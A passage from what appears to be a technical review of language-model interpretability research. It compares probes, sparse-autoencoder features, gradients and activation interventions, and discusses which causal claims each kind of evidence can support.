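|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, sets the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear, sets the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear, sets the opposite value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Non-linear, sets the opposite value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
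| RLACE | Linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, but no method did well everywhere. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to the larger Llama-3-8B.

The harmonic mean weights completeness too heavily for testing edges. An incomplete change only makes a real effect look smaller, while a change that spreads to other properties can produce a false effect. Even AlterRep moved the other noun's readout by 28 per cent of the maximum on average, which is enough to produce a false edge if that noun affects the outcome.

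The low completeness of the removal methods is harder to interpret. No English sentence has a subject without a number, so the validation probes were never trained on activations like those that removal produces. Canby and colleagues suggest that the probes may be unreliable on such activations. A high score could also be partly geometric, since pushing activations along one probe's weights also changes the output of any similar probe. But AlterRep also reduced BERT's accuracy on the verbs from 98.6 per cent to nearly zero at most settings, so its changes clearly affected the model's output.

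### What observed scores miss

Researchers often choose SAE features whose activity correlates strongly with a behaviour and then intervene on them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such observations generally can't determine the effect of the intervention. In their simplest example, an activation contains two numbers that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first number has a slope of 1, but changing the first number alone doesn't change the output. More texts wouldn't help, because the two numbers are equal in every text.

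For a linear probe, they split the gap between the predicted and actual first-order effects into three parts. The first arises when the output responds nonlinearly, so that a slope fitted across texts differs from the local slope. The second arises when the probe's readout correlates with parts of the activation that the intervention doesn't change, as in the example. The third applies to removing a feature, where the size of the change varies between texts and may be largest where the output is most sensitive.

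Guo and colleagues compared probe coefficients with the effects of intervening on features, using four pairs of models and SAEs and eleven tasks such as naming a country's capital. The largest coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects of small pushes to the same features. When the researchers removed single features, predictions from the network's gradients had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probes. The probes scored worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. They read only the last token, so they predicted zero for the many features that were active only at earlier ones.

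The size of the gap also depends on the design. The researchers compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven in each held-out group. Eleven activations vary in at most ten directions, so almost any push moves an activation outside the space they span. A larger and more varied set of texts would cover more directions, but it couldn't separate numbers that always change together.

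Gradients correctly predicted the sign of the effect for nearly every push as large as a feature's highest observed activation, but for pushes five times that size, most predictions were off by more than half the actual effect.

### Readable features that do little when pushed

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight stages of training. Probes for the answer to simple tasks had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the earliest stage, step 1,000. But pushing activations along the same probes' weights had no more effect than pushing them along random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. The effect was negative in four of the other five and positive in one. With 48 tests, about two would cross Xun's threshold by chance, so the single positive result means little.

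The experiment is good evidence that an accurate probe doesn't necessarily provide a way to control a model. Like the failed interventions in *Pretty Linear Liars*, it is weaker evidence that the models didn't use the information.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why the same push can work in one text and fail in another. Let $Jv$ be the change that a small push $v$ makes to the score of each possible next token, and let $r_c$ mark the tokens that express the concept. The change in the concept's total probability is approximately

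$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c, Jv),$$

where the standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability $p$. The first factor is *capacity*, or how much the push changes the scores at all. The second is *responsiveness*, or how much room the text leaves for the concept. The third is *alignment*, or whether the push favours the right tokens.

Responsiveness is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5 but 0.03 when $q$ is 0.001, so an otherwise identical push has about a sixteenth of the effect. Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent, while low alignment could reverse it. A test that finds no effect on the output may therefore have used texts in which the concept was very unlikely to appear. Reading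 the later feature with a linear probe avoids the problem of low responsiveness, but a push can still lack capacity or point the wrong way.

Shafran and Geva then restricted probes to directions with high capacity. This improved steering by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while median accuracy in detecting the concept fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Ordinary probes evidently put much of their weight on directions that help detection but contribute little to steering.

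*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* found that removing the components behind a probe's score barely changes the model's output, and it also tested the reverse. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that mattered for the next token but not for a toxicity probe's score changed the token every time but only moved the score from 102.5 to 101.8. Removing the features that mattered only for the score lowered it to 41.3. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* interprets this as evidence of two separable mechanisms. But the experimenters selected each set of features because it mattered for one outcome and not the other, so some separation was to be expected. They also checked only the next token, and toxicity could affect the text after it.

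Of these studies, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing edges between concepts. It extracts directions for relations such as "Tokyo is part of Japan". In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent 75 per cent of the time, and pushing along them made the model prefer a chosen new parent 56 per cent of the time. Random pushes of the same length succeeded 0.14 per cent of the time. In Qwen3 14B, the directions for plants, animals and other organisms identified the right parent 80 per cent of the time, but pushing along them changed the parent the model preferred only 12 per cent of the time.

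Sakata and colleagues also changed only the direct parent, for instance from Japan to France, and asked the model about the region and continent. In Llama, the country changed in 30 per cent of cases, the region in 56 per cent and the continent in 63 per cent. If the change had spread up the hierarchy one step at a time, the continent should not have changed more often than the country. More likely, the direction for France already contains "Western Europe" and "Europe", so one intervention changed all three. The researchers don't claim step-by-step propagation, but their results show how an intervention that changes several features at once can look like a chain of edges.

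### Which claims need an intervention

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) sorts claims by the evidence they require, using a model's refusal to answer harmful requests as an example. A probe that predicts refusals from an activation shows that refusal is decodable there. To claim that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, a researcher has to intervene on it. To claim that a particular prompt would have led to a refusal had the activation been different, the researcher needs a counterfactual for that prompt, which requires a model of what stays fixed.

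By this standard, a readout graph supports only claims about association, and establishing an arrow in the network graph requires an intervention. Joshi and colleagues add that even an intervention may not identify the concept behind an effect. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can determine from that data which of them a direction represents. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can be used to control the network, but showing that the direction is a variable the network uses requires further evidence, such as transfer to other kinds of text.

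In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That figure depends on how one reads common verbs such as "encodes". The study treats "encodes" as a potentially counterfactual claim, but many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can decode the concept. The distinction between the kinds of evidence is sound whatever the exact share of overstated claims.

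One reason to rely on readouts is that they take far fewer runs than interventions. One run per text gives every readout, so 1,000 texts take 1,000 runs. Testing the outgoing edges of 64 features on the same texts takes another 64,000 runs, and testing those of the 16,384 features in one Gemma SAE takes more than 16 million, before any controls. Gradients take much less compute. Guo and colleagues point out that one backward pass per prompt is enough to estimate the effects of all the features on a single output. Estimating edges between features takes a separate pass for each later feature, and the estimates hold only for small changes.

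Readouts can also help find features to test. Guo and colleagues still recommend observational scores for this, and in Gemma-2-2B the features chosen by one such score had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by gradients. Supporters of *pragmatic interpretability* go further and judge a method by whether it succeeds at a useful task, regardless of what it reveals about the network's internals. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is evidence of success on another only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the second task. This matters most when a readout will be used on unfamiliar texts, since one that only has to sort more reviews of the same kind can be checked on a held-out sample.

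The case for readouts is strongest when the question is about the text rather than the network. Changing the lateness feature shows how a network processes a review, not how customers react to a late delivery. An edge can even point one way in the network's graph and the other way in the world graph. If a review opens with a demand for a refund, the network may compute its dissatisfaction feature from that demand, and an intervention would correctly find an edge from refund requests to dissatisfaction, even though the customer's dissatisfaction caused the request. To recover the world graph, the analyst still needs readouts or labels from many texts, with the corrections and assumptions that these require.
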